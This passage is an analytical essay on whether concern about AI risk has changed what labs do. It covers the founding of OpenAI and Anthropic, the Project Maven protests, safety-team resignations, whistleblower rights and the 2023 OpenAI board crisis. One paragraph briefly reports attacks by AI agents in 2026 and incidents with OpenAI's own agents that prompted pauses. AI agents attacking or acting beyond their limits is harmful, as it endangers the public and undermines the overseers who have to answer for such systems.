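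In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Altman and Musk had taken the warning seriously and changed what they did because of it, but they also believed the third premise, so they responded to the danger by starting another lab to compete with the existing ones.

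In 2021 Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI colleagues founded Anthropic. He had led much of OpenAI's research, including the work on GPT-3, which showed how much language models could gain from scale. Amodei writes that the founders thought a careful company could make AI less risky than it would be without the company. Other developers could adopt the safety techniques it published, and the public could use its analyses of risk to oversee the industry better.

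Critics say both companies sped up the race they feared, and the best evidence is ChatGPT. Google had been in less of a hurry than OpenAI's founders feared in 2015, at least with chatbots. It had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but had not made it generally available, partly because it feared for its reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks and merged the company's two main AI laboratories the following spring.

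Anthropic had trained an early version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it didn't want to set off a race. This delayed the first popular chatbot by a few months at most, until OpenAI, a rival founded by people with similar worries, released one. Anthropic then released Claude in March 2023.

The founders answer that powerful AI was coming anyway and that it matters who builds it. Anthropic's delay of Mythos in 2026 suggests that their concern still influences the company's decisions. Zvi accepts that Anthropic pulls others towards better practice, but thinks that even its best practice falls far short of what superintelligence requires. If he is right, slightly better standards do little to make up for a faster race. Founding a company has had the largest and most lasting effect of any route open to people worried about AI, but nobody can say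 with confidence whether it made the world safer.

### The hiring market

In a race to the top, competition for staff, customers or reputation raises standards. Amodei's main example is recruits who tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and that a company can start such a race without being in the lead.

Zvi likes the mechanism but sees a flaw in it. Candidates for jobs at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. This mistake might do good for a while, but a company that discovered it would have less reason to keep the practice.

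Some independent evidence shows that Anthropic recruits well. In 2025 SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment records, estimated that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. But the data don't show why they moved. They may have wanted better colleagues, or shares in a company growing faster. In the survey of computing students, ethics came last among six considerations in choosing a job. Experienced AI researchers may give ethics more weight, and can more easily do so.

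OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's. The British government had asked leading developers to publish safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and sixteen companies promised to do so at the next summit, in Seoul. Recruits trained in safety may have helped, but government pressure explains the timing at least as well as a race to the top does.

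The frameworks have lasted, but the companies later added exceptions that apply when a rival is less careful. Competition for staff did not prevent this. To measure the effect of that competition, researchers would need companies' records of rejected job offers, including candidates' reasons, and the dates when managers changed the practices in question. No company has published these.

### Collective pressure

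Employees who object together are harder to replace than one who objects alone. In 2017 Google agreed to help with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war. The number of signatures later reached about 4,000, and around a dozen employees resigned.

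On 1 June Google's managers told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Google published principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons. Fewer than 5 per cent of staff at Google's parent company, Alphabet, had signed the letter, so a small minority can sometimes change a large company's policy.

The Pentagon continued Project Maven without Google. Palantir, a data company, took over much of the work and in May 2024 won a Maven contract worth up to $480 million. Google's pledge about weapons lasted six years and eight months, longer than most AI safety promises have. When Google removed it in February 2025, two of its executives explained the new principles partly by citing global competition for leadership in AI.

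Project Maven supports the third premise and counts against the strict form of the fourth. A shared moral objection changed what Google did for years but barely slowed the technology. Google also gave up little revenue at first. The original contract was reportedly worth at most $15 million, while the company's yearly revenue was more than $100 billion. Managers had hoped, however, that much larger contracts would follow.

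The protesters could object to weapons without AI safety training, but they needed bargaining power, which may have declined. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. It then dismissed more employees and kept the contract.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The rule they asked for would also cover their employers' rivals, so it answers the third premise much better than the 2018 request by Google's staff that the company give up a contract, which a rival could then take.

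The disadvantage is that a company can agree with such a letter and carry on until the government acts. Two months later Amodei published an essay with almost the same title, and several rivals endorsed it. His essay may owe something to the letter, but the attacks by AI agents that summer had given him other reasons to write. OpenAI's August and September pauses followed incidents with its own agents, so they are poor evidence that the letter worked. By early December Congress had passed no law to slow development. The letter had not led any company to give up a project, so rivals had no abandoned work to take over.

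### Leaving

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team within days.

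Less than two weeks after the resignations, OpenAI's board set up a committee on safety and security. In September 2024 the board made it independent of management, with the power to delay a model's release. The timing suggests that the resignations helped prompt the committee's creation, though OpenAI was also about to train a new model and had other critics.

Before the end of May 2024, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead a similar team. Anthropic may have gained only what OpenAI lost, as with the financial advisers who left employers with scandals. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which aims to build only superintelligence and had raised $1 billion by September, so a resignation over safety had produced another developer.

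Daniel Kokotajlo, another OpenAI researcher, had a clearer effect. When he left in April 2024, he refused to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on these agreements in May, Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from them. In June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, including Kokotajlo, called for a right to warn the public about risks. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

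Kokotajlo's case did not slow the development of any model, but it gave others more freedom to speak, and hiring a replacement for him could not undo that. A binding rule now protects part of that freedom, at least in California. The letter was one of several influences on that law, since lawmakers had already been debating whistleblower protections.

Other resignations have had no visible effect. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Later that month Anthropic still dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Sharma hadn't presented his departure as a protest against that decision, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic ignored him.

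### Whether safety training feeds the race

Safety courses could make AI more dangerous if they mainly supply skilled staff to the companies racing to develop it. BlueDot Impact advertises that hundreds of its graduates work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. GovAI (2025) also lists Google DeepMind among its alumni's destinations. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that about 30 former fellows, or 4.5 per cent of those in his data, now worked for frontier developers outside their safety teams.

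If that is roughly right, few fellows openly change sides. But safety teams can also speed up development. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Leike and Amodei, showed how to use people's judgements to train an AI to behave as those people wanted. They meant this as safety research, but the method later helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people would use. In his reply to Thomas-Walters, Kidd acknowledged that people in the field still seriously disagree about whether the method has been good or bad for safety.

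Defenders of the programmes can say, probably correctly, that companies with billions of dollars would have found good engineers anyway. But the same reasoning reduces the credit the programmes can claim. If a fellowship graduate is easy to replace in a product team, she may also be easy to replace in a safety team, unless safety skills are much rarer. The programmes do most good when they teach skills that companies would otherwise lack, or when their graduates are willing to object to something other employees would accept.

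Safety work outside the companies largely avoids speeding up AI developers. A fellow who helps a Senate committee write a testing requirement does not help a developer move faster. According to Clay, most alumni who stay in the AI safety field have jobs at non-profits, although such organisations also publish research that developers can use.

### Who decides

The programmes also reach few of the people who set budgets and release dates. Most of their students are early in their careers, and someone who took a course in 2022 is unlikely to run a laboratory by 2026. Even OpenAI's team on superintelligence, which had famous leaders and a public promise of resources, struggled to get the computing power it needed.

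Even formal authority may not be enough to change a company's course. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose members included the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board said he had not been consistently candid with it, and its members' concerns were only partly about safety. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

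Many of those employees may have been sincerely loyal, but they also had a lot to lose, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The directors had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but they could not make his removal last because staff and investors could take most of the company elsewhere. Collective pressure worked much faster than it had against Project Maven, and this time it protected the chief executive.

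Training a few directors would not have solved that problem, because they would also have needed the staff's support. This is a reason to teach ordinary engineers too, even though they will never set release dates. At Google in 2018, a few thousand such people were enough to change a decision their managers had already made.
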